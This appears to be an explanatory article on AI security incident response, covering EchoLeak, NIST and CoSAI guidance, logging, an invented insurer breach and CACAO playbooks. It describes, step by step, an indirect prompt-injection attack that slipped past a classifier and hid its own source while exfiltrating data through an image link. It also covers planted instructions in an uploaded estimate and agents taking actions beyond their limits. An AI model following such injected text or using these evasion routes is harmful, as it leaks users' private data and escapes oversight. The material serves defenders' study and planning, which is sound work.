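# Industry guidelines for AI security incidents and catalogues of open-source AI security tools

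## AI security incidents, incident response and the coalitions that write guidance

An AI security incident is an event that compromises, or seriously threatens, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or anything it can reach. Incident response is organised work to prepare for such events, detect and contain them, remove the cause, restore service and learn from what happened. Organisations have long had written procedures for incidents in ordinary computing. Since 2025, several bodies have published guidance specifically for AI systems, including the Coalition for Secure AI (a group of mostly technology companies), the software security foundation OWASP and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Other projects have begun to list open-source tools that protect these systems. A flaw in one Microsoft product shows why the older procedures leave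 gaps.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, a security company now owned by Cato Networks, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it fetches text from the company's mail, files and chats and answers from that text. The fetched text goes into the same prompt as the employee's question, and the model cannot reliably tell reference material from instructions. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this weakness by supplying text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker types the text into the chat in the direct form, and plants it in something the model will later read in the indirect form, which the researchers used.

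Their attack, which they named EchoLeak, had to get past several defences in turn. The first was a guardrail, a filter or rule that checks a model's inputs or outputs. Microsoft's was a classifier that looked for injected instructions in incoming text. In the team's account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) explained that they worded the email as if its instructions were meant for the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot, and the classifier let it through.

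Next, Copilot had to fetch the email. Many retrieval systems split long documents into chunks, turn each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fetch the chunks closest in meaning to the question. The team did not know how Microsoft's system worked internally, so they wrote one very long email with headings such as employee onboarding, HR questions and leave of absence, and repeated the attack instructions under each one. A question on any of those subjects could then lead Copilot to fetch the attack instructions.

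In the email, the team instructed Copilot to take the most sensitive item it could see and attach it to a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot stripped ordinary external links from its answers but missed a variant notation that puts the address on a separate line. A user would still have to click a link, so the team had Copilot produce an image, which a browser loads automatically. The browser could contact only approved domains, so the team sent the data through an approved Microsoft Teams address that would fetch any other address on request. The team also instructed Copilot not to mention the email, "for compliance reasons".

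"Zero-click" therefore means that the employee clicks on nothing harmful. The employee still has to ask Copilot a question that brings in the email.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates Microsoft's fix to May 2025 and the public disclosure, as CVE-2025-32711, to 11 June. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers and said it knew of no real attack that had used the flaw, as SC Media reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. EchoLeak was therefore strictly a vulnerability with a working demonstration, and it counts as an incident only because of the words "seriously threatens". According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored its severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). A company that prioritises its work by severity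 score would treat the flaw differently depending on which score it used.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection being used to steal data in a production system. That is probably too strong. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a commentary on the discoverers' article, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, fixed by Microsoft in July 2024, where a phishing email made the assistant collect inbox data and hide it in a link. Unlike EchoLeak, that attack required the victim to click. Willison argues that the danger arises wherever one system combines access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders and some way to send data out.

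### What isolating and patching would have missed

Suppose a company had discovered such an email in March 2025, before the fix. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the standard US reference on incident response, lists typical containment measures such as quarantining malware, moving a compromised machine to an isolated network and halting an infected container. For removal, it lists deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and dealing with the vulnerabilities the attacker used. In this case there would be no malware to delete and no breached account to disable, and only Microsoft could patch the vulnerability. The employee's laptop would also be clean, and isolating it would leave the email in the mailbox, where Copilot could fetch it again when the employee logged in from a phone.

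The company could still delete every copy of the email, cut Copilot off from outside mail, and try to work out which answers had drawn on the message and what data had leaked. The last step is the hardest, because Copilot had been instructed not to cite the email and the browser's request went to a Microsoft address, which looks like normal traffic. ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, was even harder to investigate. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the stolen data left from the provider's servers, so the customer's own telemetry (records of system activity) might contain no trace of the theft.

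Attacks on language models are often harder to reproduce than ordinary malware attacks. Language models usually pick each next word partly at random, so the same email and question may produce a leak on one run and a harmless answer on the next. A slightly different question may also retrieve different chunks. Investigators therefore learn very little from a single replay that produces no leak, and they have to test a fix many times with varied wording.

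Patching one attack route does not secure the whole product. Microsoft published another Copilot information-disclosure flaw in October 2025. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists it with the same 9.3 score and no known exploitation. The one-sentence description identifies the flaw as command injection but does not give the route. Reddy and Gujral explain that this class of weakness persists because a program can check a database query against a strict format, but natural language has no such format.

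Conventional security can still help here. The later steps of the EchoLeak attack abused ordinary web features, and ordinary measures would have stopped it. In Reddy and Gujral's comparison of defences, a strict list of permitted web addresses stops the automatic leak, while separating trusted from untrusted text in the prompt does not stop it on its own. They based the comparison on public material and ran no experiments, so it is only a plausible argument.

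### The wider vocabulary

The term "AI incident" is broader than "AI security incident" and covers any event in which an AI system's behaviour causes or threatens harm, with or without an attacker. If a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, that is an AI incident, but it is not an AI security incident unless someone tampered with the chatbot or data or a service is at risk. Poisoning means corrupting the training data, stored memory or reference documents that a model relies on. It overlaps with indirect prompt injection, since both can involve a planted document. A responder can delete a planted document in minutes, but a model trained on corrupted data may need retraining.

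An agent is a system in which a model plans and acts through tools over several steps, for instance by running code or sending messages. Agents can cause control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that it wasn't instructed to take and that breach the limits its operator set. Nelson and colleagues use a definition of an incident from a 2014 US law. This definition might cover control incidents, because it includes violations of security policy as well as threats to confidentiality, integrity and availability, but every example they give begins with an attacker.

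### The response cycle

Nelson and colleagues wrote SP 800-61 revision 3 for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, which announced the final text on 3 April 2025 (NIST, 2025). The AI guidance builds on the document's incident response cycle.

The previous version, from 2012, had four phases in a cycle: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. That suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a separate team could deal with one in a day or two. Nelson and colleagues argue that incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so companies cannot wait until the end to learn from them. They therefore replaced the phases with the six Functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, much of which continues whether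 or not there has been an incident. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself. Companies can collect lessons from all six Functions at any time under Improvement, a category within Identify, and feed them back into the Functions.

The right-hand column below applies the Functions to an attack like EchoLeak; NIST's document has no such example.

| Function | What the organisation does | In a case like EchoLeak |
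|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets strategy, policy and authority | Decides in advance who may switch the assistant off |
| Identify | Learns its risks and makes improvements | Lists the mail and files that the assistant can read |
| Protect | Puts safeguards in place | Keeps outside mail away from internal files |
| Detect | Finds and analyses possible attacks | Searches prompts, fetched documents and answers for odd links |
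| Respond | Acts on the incident | Cuts off outside mail, deletes the message, traces what leaked |
| Recover | Restores systems and operations | Restores access after repeated tests |

Nelson and colleagues rate Respond and Recover as high priority for incident work and Govern as low, because governance mostly supports a response indirectly. However, they rate a written incident response policy as high priority. Two of their other points are worded generally but are important for AI. A customer and its service provider should agree in their contract on who may do what during an incident, including whether the provider may shut a service down. A team should also look for signs of compromise beyond the known target, or it will underestimate the damage. With EchoLeak, that would mean checking every mailbox that received the message.

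Nelson and colleagues deliberately left detailed instructions out of the document because techniques change too often and vary too much between organisations for one fixed publication to cover them. They advise organisations to write their own procedures and mention playbooks as a convenient form. A playbook is a written or machine-readable sequence of response steps for one kind of incident. Other bodies have written detailed instructions for AI systems.

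### Who writes the guidance, and with what authority

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group hosted by the standards body OASIS Open, which announced it at the Aspen Security Forum on 18 July 2024 (OASIS Open, 2024). Its founding premier sponsors were Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and PayPal. The other founding sponsors were Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, Chainguard, Cohere, GenLab, OpenAI and Wiz (CoSAI, 2024). A governing board manages the agenda, and a technical steering committee oversees the working groups, one of which wrote the coalition's incident response framework. Anyone may make technical contributions for free, and sponsors cover the costs, according to CoSAI's project page.

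The Coalition for Secure AI's membership has grown, and its premier sponsors have changed. When Meta joined as a premier sponsor on 3 February 2026, the coalition had more than 40 partner organisations, according to OASIS Open's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026). Intel and Palo Alto Networks were no longer listed as premier sponsors, though Palo Alto Networks had been in November 2025.

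OWASP is best known for its ranked lists of common software weaknesses. Its GenAI Security Project commissioned a panel of experts to write the *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) for security staff who know little about generative AI. CISA, a US government agency, published a playbook on sharing information about AI incidents through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies and foreign governments. About 150 specialists helped shape the playbook in two simulated incidents hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI.

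The groups that write this guidance overlap. OWASP now has a seat on CoSAI's technical steering committee, according to CoSAI (2026), and Omar Santos of Cisco, who co-chairs CoSAI's governing board, endorsed CISA's playbook in the agency's announcement. Agreement between their documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

The Open Secure AI Alliance is a newer group that aims to build and share open defensive tools. Nvidia announced it in July 2026, days after the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the Linux Foundation now runs it. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported a first set of proposed guidelines in August. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) noted that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were not members, though all four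 have sponsored CoSAI. When asked whether rivals would share information, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford conceded that commercial motives would always play a part and pointed to the number of applicants. That number shows interest in joining but is little evidence of willingness to share.

All this guidance is voluntary for private companies. NIST offers its document for voluntary use outside government, CISA's playbook covers voluntary information sharing, and neither CoSAI nor OWASP has legal power. Laws and contracts may still require a company to report a breach.

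Many of the contributors also sell security products. Employees of Cisco and Trend Micro led the group behind CoSAI's framework, and OASIS Open's *OASIS Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes EY, Protect AI, Trend Micro* (2024) lists HiddenLayer and Lasso Security, whose business is protecting AI systems, among the coalition's members. Such firms are worth listening to because they see more attacks than most, but they also benefit when readers decide they need to buy security products.

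Ravia wrote that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the EchoLeak attack, and he recommended his company's own guardrail. But the company, Aim Security, acknowledged on its product page for the flaw, *EchoLeak*, that customers can configure Copilot to ignore outside email. Microsoft may have added that option only when it repaired the flaw, which Reddy and Gujral's account would allow. Either way, it makes sense for anyone writing a response plan to check for a free setting before buying a filter.

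Much of the work in an incident response plan depends on software that records prompts, filters text or sends test attacks to check whether a fix works. With a catalogue, a maintained and searchable list of these tools, responders can choose what they need before an emergency, if the entries are accurate and someone has tested the tools.

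## The Coalition for Secure AI's framework: incident categories and response steps

NIST left the detailed steps of incident response to others, and CoSAI wrote a set for AI systems. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) is dated 27 October 2025, and most of its editors worked for Cisco, IBM, Lenovo, Microsoft, Thomson Reuters or Trend Micro. The approval line gives the year as 2026, evidently a misprint, since OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced the document on 18 November 2025. It still seems to be the current version, since CoSAI listed it in a July 2026 overview of its work and had announced no replacement on its blog by 5 October.

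The framework covers language model applications, RAG systems and agents. It refers readers to older guidance, such as NIST's, for everything that ordinary incident response already handles. A quick-start table maps the advice onto NIST's six Functions, but the detailed workflow keeps the four phases from 2012 that NIST dropped in 2025. A sequence of phases is easier to follow in an emergency, but a company that has rebuilt its plan around the Functions will have to translate the phases into them.

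### Two lists of incident types

CoSAI sorts AI security incidents into five domains containing 20 types. The right-hand column compares them with a statement near the end of the document about what the coalition works on.

| Domain | Incident types | Types outside the scope statement |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Data poisoning; data leakage; data integrity violations | None |
| Model | Model theft or extraction; model inversion; backdoor attacks; model fooling | None |
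| Deployment | Prompt injection; indirect prompt injection; jailbreaking; abuse generation; rogue agentic AI | Abuse generation |
| Infrastructure | Unauthorised access; API or service abuse; dependency exploitation | None |
| User interaction | Malicious code generation; phishing content generation; output manipulation; hallucination exploitation; regional or cultural bias | All except output manipulation |

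Model inversion means recovering private training data from a model's replies. A backdoor is hidden behaviour activated by a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Model fooling means making small changes to an input, such as putting tape on a road sign, to mislead the model. Jailbreaking means wording a request so that it bypasses the model's safety rules, whereas abuse generation means harmful output in reply to a harmless prompt. Dependency exploitation is an attack on the software libraries that the AI system uses.

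The executive summary instead lists four classes. "Performance and robustness failures" covers model drift (accuracy falls as the incoming data changes), adversarial evasion, and unexpected or harmful outputs. "Security vulnerabilities" covers data poisoning, model inversion, and model theft. "Ethics, fairness and bias" covers biased decisions, decisions that nobody can explain, and unintended social consequences. "Misuse and abuse" covers deepfakes, disinformation, and AI-assisted attacks.

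This list is closer to the wider idea of an AI incident, because a model can drift or discriminate without any attacker. Surprisingly, it does not name prompt injection and has no equivalent of the infrastructure domain. The nearest entry to prompt injection, adversarial evasion, is listed under performance. CoSAI's reading guide makes the mismatch worse by directing security chiefs to the executive summary and incident responders to the five domains. A chief who asks how many "performance failures" occurred last quarter may be asking a team that has no such category.

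The scope statement excludes ethics, fairness, explainability, bias detection, safety, consumer privacy, misinformation, hallucinations, deepfakes, and the generation of malware or phishing. On a plain reading, this rules out five of the 20 types in the table, as well as the whole ethics class and both misuse entries in the executive summary. The statement describes the coalition's work as a whole, so the editors may have made their lists broader than the advice that follows. None of the framework's six sample playbooks covers phishing, hallucination or bias. A responder can therefore file a phishing campaign under "user interaction" and then find almost no instructions for it.

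In its triage step, CoSAI tells responders to classify an incident by the five domains, but it based those domains on both "the attack vector and impact area". EchoLeak, the Copilot attack, would be an indirect prompt injection (deployment) by its attack vector and a data leakage (data) by its impact, and CoSAI gives no rule for choosing between them. Two analysts could classify identical incidents differently, which would make any count of incidents by domain unreliable. The simplest remedy is to record both the attack vector and the impact, in separate fields on the incident form.

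Responders should also expect to change the category as they learn more. In CoSAI's examples, a self-driving car may misread a road sign because someone altered its sensor data, which is a data integrity violation, or because someone taped over the sign, which is model fooling. Planted documents are also hard to categorize, because CoSAI's definition of data poisoning covers only training data. A planted reference document would count as indirect prompt injection if it contains instructions, but data integrity violation fits better if it contains only a false fact, such as a wrong bank account number.

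CoSAI's closest category to a control incident is "rogue agentic AI", which it defines only as an agent taking unexpected actions. Its example is an assistant that closes a curtain when the user says "thanks". The same definition would cover an agent that deletes a customer database, so a company needs its own threshold for when an unexpected action becomes an incident. Someone also needs to be responsible for incidents outside CoSAI's scope. For example, if someone uses a company's chatbot to write phishing emails, the security team should record the case and pass it to whoever handles abuse of the service.

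### What the logs should contain

CoSAI lists ten types of telemetry. Six record activity:

- each use of the model
- the steps an agent takes
- the steps of a RAG process run by an agent
- calls to tools
- messages in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data
- changes to the system itself, such as updates and shutdowns

The other four record a detector's findings about prompt injection, risky content, model drift and suspected incidents. A company should not rely on these findings alone, because a detector can miss an attack. In the EchoLeak attack, Microsoft's classifier let the malicious email through, so a log of detected injections would not have included it. A log of fetched documents and raw answers could have exposed the attack.

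Ordinary security logs record network traffic, logins, file changes and running programs. Microsoft warns that companies without AI-specific signals may first hear of an incident from customers or social media.

CoSAI also lists 12 attributes to log, which are easier to follow in an example. The incident below and all its numbers are invented. Suppose an insurer lets repair garages ask a RAG assistant about their own jobs. The assistant searches all claim files, including estimates that garages upload. Only a line in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) tells it not to reveal other customers' details. An attacker with one garage's password uploads an estimate with hidden text that falsely identifies the person asking as an auditor entitled to see every claim. Days later, the attacker starts asking the assistant questions at night.

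| Attribute | What it helps to find | One record from the invented incident |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | The order of events | Wednesday, 02:14 |
| Identity | The person or machine responsible | Garage 118's account |
| Prompt text | Injected instructions | A request for recent claims with addresses |
| Completion text | Leaked or harmful output | Names and addresses of 14 customers |
| Model name and version | An unauthorised change of model | The approved version |
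| Token usage | Scraping or overload | 1,900 tokens; the usual figure is 300 |
| Latency | Overload or misuse | 6.2 seconds; the usual figure is 1.4 |
| Retrieved documents | Planted or forbidden documents | 14 claim files and estimate 4471 |
| Tool calls | Misuse of tools | None |
| Confidence score | Uncertainty or manipulation | Not available |
| Drift metrics | Gradual changes in inputs or outputs | No change |
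| Trace or session identifier | Related records | A session of 240 questions |

The confidence score suits a classifier better than a chatbot, because a language model gives a probability for each token (a word fragment), not for whether the whole answer is right. Drift metrics describe many records together, so they are of little use for judging a single answer.

The 12 attributes also omit the system prompt and other settings used with the model, as well as changes to an assistant's memory. CoSAI calls it essential to recover the prompt and settings, and recommends keeping every version of the prompt. Its launch post (CoSAI, 2025) includes memory changes among the telemetry to capture. Without a record of these changes, an investigator may be unable to connect a harmful answer today with text that an attacker planted in the memory last month. CoSAI presents the 12 as only some of the essential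 attributes, so a company can add the missing ones.

Raw outputs matter because a model's replies vary from run to run. In the insurer's case, the stored answers are the only record of whose addresses the attacker received. If the team asked the 240 questions again, it would get different answers and could not use them to decide which customers to notify. A log with only token counts would show unusual activity that night but would not identify the affected customers.

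Storing every prompt and answer creates a large archive of personal data. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating this archive as sensitive, with strict access controls, time limits and masking where feasible. But an insurer that had masked the addresses would have removed the evidence it needed. Keeping the full text for a limited period, with restricted access, is safer for an investigation.

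CoSAI tells companies to set their retention goals when they design the system, but doesn't suggest a period. Meghnagi and colleagues imagine a company that discovers a prompt injection three weeks after the injection began to work. If that company kept logs for only 14 days, it would have lost the logs from the first week. CoSAI also wants companies to track which user inputs enter later training data, since an attacker's text could otherwise carry over into the next model.

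### From the alert to restored service

Garages usually send the insurer's assistant about ten questions a day. Garage 118's account sent 240 in two hours, which triggered an alert for unusual volume. Meghnagi and colleagues point out that a chatbot revealing another user's data looks like any other successful request in network traffic. The insurer caught the attack only because it had measured normal use of the assistant. An attacker asking ten questions a day would have escaped this alert, so CoSAI also recommends human checks on samples of high-risk activity and classifiers that look for suspicious conversations.

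**Triage.** In CoSAI's triage step, the analyst confirms and classifies the incident, estimates its impact and sets a priority. In this case, the analyst reads several answers, sees other customers' addresses and confirms a leak. Estimate 4471 appears in every record, so the analyst searches the whole log for it and finds 25 more answers, bringing the suspect total to 265. Those 25 went to nine other garages whose ordinary questions had fetched the estimate, and blocking one account would not have revealed them.

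The analyst records indirect prompt injection as the route and data leakage as the effect. Personal data has left the company, so the lawyers join at once to check the reporting deadlines. CoSAI sets priority by impact but gives no numerical scale, so the analyst takes one from OWASP's guide. Meghnagi and colleagues would also ask what the attacker's session could have reached. It could have reached every claim file, and if the insurer had not kept the raw answers, it would have to assume that all the files had leaked.

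An analyst might want a language model's help reading 265 answers and a suspicious estimate. CoSAI warns that attackers can target AI-based forensic tools, and the hidden passage in the estimate could manipulate the analyst's model as well as the assistant. CoSAI suggests running such tools in an isolated environment. Meghnagi and colleagues add that a commercial model's safety rules may make it refuse to examine attack text, so they recommend arranging access to another model beforehand.

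The team copies the logs, the system prompt, the search settings and the original estimate as evidence. It also copies the vector database, which holds the text chunks and the lists of numbers used to search them. CoSAI also lists the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) as something to copy, but the insurer rents its model and can only note the version. Someone records who copied what and when, so that the evidence can be trusted later.

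**Containment.** The team blocks the account, removes estimate 4471 from the search index without deleting the file, and suspends uploads from all garages. It also stops the garages from using the assistant until the cause is clear, so they telephone instead.

**Eradication.** Removing the estimate and rebuilding the index gets rid of this attack, and searching other uploads for similar passages may turn up more. The underlying fault is that the assistant could retrieve any claim file when answering a garage, and only a sentence in the system prompt protected those files. CoSAI tells teams to fix the fundamental vulnerability and not just the symptom, which here means changing the search so that each garage can retrieve only its own jobs. An attacker could still persuade the assistant that a garage is an auditor, but the assistant would have no other garage's files to reveal.

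The team then has to show that the repair works. Meghnagi and colleagues, consultants at Deloitte Italy, argue that traditional response frameworks are designed for systems that behave deterministically, have flaws that a patch can fix, and leave evidence in familiar places. AI systems often meet none of these conditions, so investigators have to reconstruct events from logs instead of re-running the attack. The article contains no experiment, but the objection is sound.

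CoSAI's framework tells investigators to allow for non-deterministic behaviour and to keep the raw outputs, which makes it possible to reconstruct an incident. It also recommends trying to reproduce the attack after a repair, but does not suggest how many times. If an attack works with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. For an attack that works one time in 20, 20 attempts will all fail about 36% of the time. A team needs 59 failures in a row before that chance falls below 5%. Even then, the result applies only to the wording the team tried.

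The objection is weaker when ordinary code provides the protection. The insurer's new search restriction either blocks other garages' files or does not, so testers can check it like any other permission. A repair that only makes the system prompt firmer still needs the repeated tests.

Changing a prompt or a filter can also alter behaviour that seems unrelated. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend re-running a standing set of attacks and normal tasks after every repair. CoSAI similarly asks for performance, safety and compliance checks before a system returns to use.

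**Recovery.** The insurer restores the assistant in stages, first to its own claims staff for two days, then to ten garages, then to the rest. Uploads resume last, with a person checking each file before it enters the index. For a month, any account that asks more than 30 questions an hour triggers an alert. CoSAI recommends management approval at the important stages and a review within one to two weeks of resolving the incident. The review should establish whether the cause was a badly implemented control, an operational failure, a new attack technique or, as in the insurer's case, a design flaw.

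### Containment by architecture

The insurer could contain its incident by quarantining a document because its assistant drew its answers from documents. CoSAI gives different containment measures for five kinds of system. It also breaks each kind into the components an attacker might target, and the table shows how many components each kind has.

| System | Components | Containment measures |
|---|---|---|
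| Basic language model | 6 | Check inputs, lower the temperature, filter content |
| Model with memory | 8 | Reset the memory, isolate sessions, purge conversation history |
| RAG | 11 | Quarantine data sources, check what the search returns |
| Agent | 10 | Disable tools, tighten authorisation, check for excess privileges |
| Agent with RAG | 15 | Combine the measures above, with attention to the interfaces |

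Agents that use RAG have the most components, but CoSAI's framework gives the least advice for them. It offers one line about combining the other measures, so the team responsible has to decide the order of the steps itself. Disabling the tools first is usually sensible, because a misled agent without tools can still produce bad text but cannot send, delete or buy anything.

Lowering the temperature is a doubtful measure. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, so a lower value makes replies more predictable. If the model's most likely reply to an injected instruction is to obey it, a lower temperature will make the attack more reliable.

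CoSAI's measures for a model with memory include purging the memory and conversation history, which destroys evidence an investigator needs. This conflicts with CoSAI's own advice to make forensic copies before containment. In other systems, copying first can prolong the attack. A large vector database may take hours to copy, and an attacker who still has access can keep extracting data during that time.

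CoSAI asks teams to contain an incident without destroying evidence, but doesn't say what to do when there isn't time for both. The practical answer is to start with reversible steps, such as blocking an account, disconnecting a tool or detaching a memory store, which stop the damage without erasing anything. The team can then copy the evidence before purging anything. If erasing something is the only quick way to stop a serious leak, it makes sense to erase it and record what was lost.

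Reversible steps have to be prepared before an incident. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend a graduated plan for each system and regular rehearsals. They emphasise being able to disconnect an agent from one service within minutes without redeploying the whole application. A company that can only leave its assistant on or switch it off will hesitate to act, particularly if customers depend on it. CoSAI recommends quarterly discussion exercises, plus technical drills in which staff practise containment and measure how long it takes.

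### Who has to act

Within a company, CoSAI makes the incident commander accountable for taking a model offline, which means having the final authority and answering for the result. An AI engineer is responsible for carrying out the task. Legal and compliance staff are accountable for external communications.

The framework devotes one paragraph to the division of duties between companies. Providers, which include model developers, agent developers and API hosts, are responsible for the model's robustness, its safety training, the computers it runs on and standard guardrails. Consumers are responsible for prompts and context, filtering in the application, compliance and detecting incidents. CoSAI counts both application developers and the organisations that use their products as consumers, so Microsoft, as the developer of Copilot, is in the same group as a company that subscribes to it,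 even though only Microsoft could fix EchoLeak. The paragraph also does not assign responsibility for containing an incident that involves both a provider and a consumer.

CoSAI returned to the problem in May 2026. Its *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026) describes the usual dispute, in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer and the application team blames the model. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) is meant to prevent this. It divides an AI system into five layers (business and usage, information, application, platform and model provider) and states that each activity should have exactly one accountable party.

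In CoSAI's example, a prompt injection gets past a chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data. Four parties share responsibility, and each has something specific to repair even if several controls failed together. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is responsible for isolating its customers' systems from one another, which limits the damage. The application developer is responsible for the guardrails and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot may read and maintaining an incident response procedure.

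The document also assigns accountability for each kind of text in a prompt, according to how much of the system the customer runs.

| Text in the prompt | Customer rents only computing infrastructure | Customer builds on an AI platform | Customer buys a finished application |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's question or data | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| System prompt | Customer | Customer | Application developer |
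| Retrieved documents | Customer | Shared | Application developer |
| Agent's planning and tool prompts | Customer | Agent platform provider | Application developer |
| Built-in safety prompts | Model provider | Model provider | Model provider |

This is more useful than the 2025 paragraph. CoSAI lists Microsoft 365 Copilot as a finished application, so Microsoft is accountable for the documents Copilot retrieves, which included the EchoLeak email. The table works less well for the invented insurer, which built its assistant on a platform. Indirect prompt injections enter through retrieved documents, and for platforms the table lists accountability for those documents as "shared", despite the principle of one accountable party.

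CoSAI assigns accountability according to how independently an agent acts, from level 0, which only provides information, to level 5, which makes decisions across several fields that people review afterwards. The user or the user's organisation is accountable at levels 0 and 1, and the application developer is accountable at levels 2 and 3. At levels 4 and 5, the developer shares accountability with the agent provider, and the deploying organisation remains accountable for setting the agent's limits. CoSAI advises companies that use level 5 agents to get the provider's accountability for decisions written into the contract.

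For agents, the 2026 document also extends the logging list to human overrides, messages between agents and attempts to cross a boundary, which would all help investigate a control incident. At levels 4 and 5, companies should test the kill switch monthly or after each deployment. An example table of human interventions allows ten seconds for an immediate halt after a safety violation, which the incident commander must authorize. Few companies could reach a commander that fast, so the commander would have to approve an automatic halt in advance.

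CoSAI does not fully settle who is responsible for each step of incident response, which is what a response plan most needs to establish. The appendix on incident response is a sample prompt that asks an AI model to work out who owns detection, containment, eradication and lessons learned after a chatbot leaks personal data. A company can use the layers to draft an answer, but the AI model's output does not bind the company's suppliers.

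CoSAI also states that the document sets no consequences for parties that fail in their duties, and leaves those to regulation, contracts and governance policy. The deploying organisation may still be liable to a customer. Air Canada had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted the airline's policy on bereavement fares. The insurer would therefore need a contract with its platform provider that specifies who may switch off document retrieval, how quickly the provider must hand over logs, and what the provider owes if it does neither.

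## The Coalition for Secure AI's sample playbooks and case studies

CoSAI's workflow is general, so a team still has to work out how to apply each step to a particular attack. The framework includes sample playbooks for six attacks, written in a format that software can read and, in principle, carry out. Automation helps most while data is leaking, because software can suspend a session in seconds, while an on-call analyst has to log in first.

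### The CACAO format

The format is CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations). OASIS, the coalition's host, developed it because organisations had no standard way to share playbooks with one another or move them between security products.

OASIS's *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, dated 27 November 2023, defines eight types of playbook, each with at least one required activity. In the table below, an indicator is a sign of an attack, such as a known malicious address.

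| Type | Purpose | Compulsory activity |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Warn people about an incident or threat | Compose the message |
| Detection | Find a known attack or suspicious activity | Match an indicator |
| Investigation | Establish what an incident affected | Identify indicators |
| Prevention | Stop an expected attack | Configure systems securely |
| Mitigation | Limit the damage until a full repair is possible | Restrict capabilities to eliminate the risk |
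| Remediation | Return systems to normal | Restore capabilities |
| Attack | Test defences with a simulated attack | Set out the sequence of attack steps |
| Engagement | Deceive or disrupt an attacker | Prepare, carry out and analyse the deception |

A playbook's workflow is a set of linked steps that begins with a start step and finishes with an end step. Between them, action steps carry out tasks, a playbook-action step runs another playbook, and a parallel step runs several branches at once. The other three step types are if-condition, which tests whether something is true; switch-condition, which picks a branch according to a value; and while-condition, which repeats a branch for as long as a test holds.

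Each action step contains commands. A command can be a line of code, a request to another system's programming interface, or a plain instruction to a person, such as OASIS's example of disconnecting a machine and calling the security operations centre. Each action step must also name an "agent", which in CACAO means the person, team or device that carries out the command. This use of the word is unrelated to AI agents, so "executor" would be less confusing.

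To run a playbook, software therefore needs a starting point, an action for each step, a person or system to carry it out, and the step that follows. It also needs login details for the systems it controls. COSSAS's *Executable playbooks*, the documentation for an open-source engine that runs CACAO files, explains how the engine moves between steps. The `on_completion` property gives the next step, or a playbook can give separate next steps for success and failure. The criteria for success depend on the component that executes the step, so a team should check each component's criteria. For example, a server might accept a request to suspend a session before the session has stopped.

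CACAO also has safeguards for sharing playbooks. Only a playbook's creator may issue a new version under the same identifier, and the creator can add a digital signature that lets recipients check that nobody has altered the file. This matters because a response playbook may contain commands that cancel passwords or shut down services, and an attacker who could edit the playbook could use it to do either.

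### The six samples

| Sample | What it looks for | Containment | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data poisoning | Unusual distributions or labels in the data | None | None; a person reviews the scores |
| Prompt injection | Known attack wording | Suspend the session, filter the document or disable the agent | None beyond filtering the document |
| Memory injection (MINJA) | Odd or duplicated memory entries | Block the affected memory and isolate the session | Delete or relabel entries; reset the agent if needed |
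| Poison-RAG | Suspicious tags on items | Remove the item from the search index | Correct the tags and rebuild the index |
| Cloud credential theft | Unusual requests to cloud services | Isolate the machine and revoke its credentials | Remove excess permissions |
| AgentPoison | Unusual memory records or retrievals | Quarantine the records | Purge the records and update the index |

The cloud playbook is the most complete of the six, although it covers a cloud breach that could happen without an AI system. It is the only one with a step for notifying regulators and customers, and the only one that ends by recording the root cause and lessons learned. The framework has no sample playbook for model theft or for a control incident, such as an agent deleting a customer database.

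The prompt injection playbook begins with a scan of user input, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack wording. If the scan finds nothing, the playbook ends. Otherwise, a second decision identifies the channel through which the injection arrived:

- If it came from the user, the playbook suspends the session and asks a person to review the prompt history.
- If it came from a retrieved page or document, the playbook applies stricter checks, lowers the document's ranking or removes its content.
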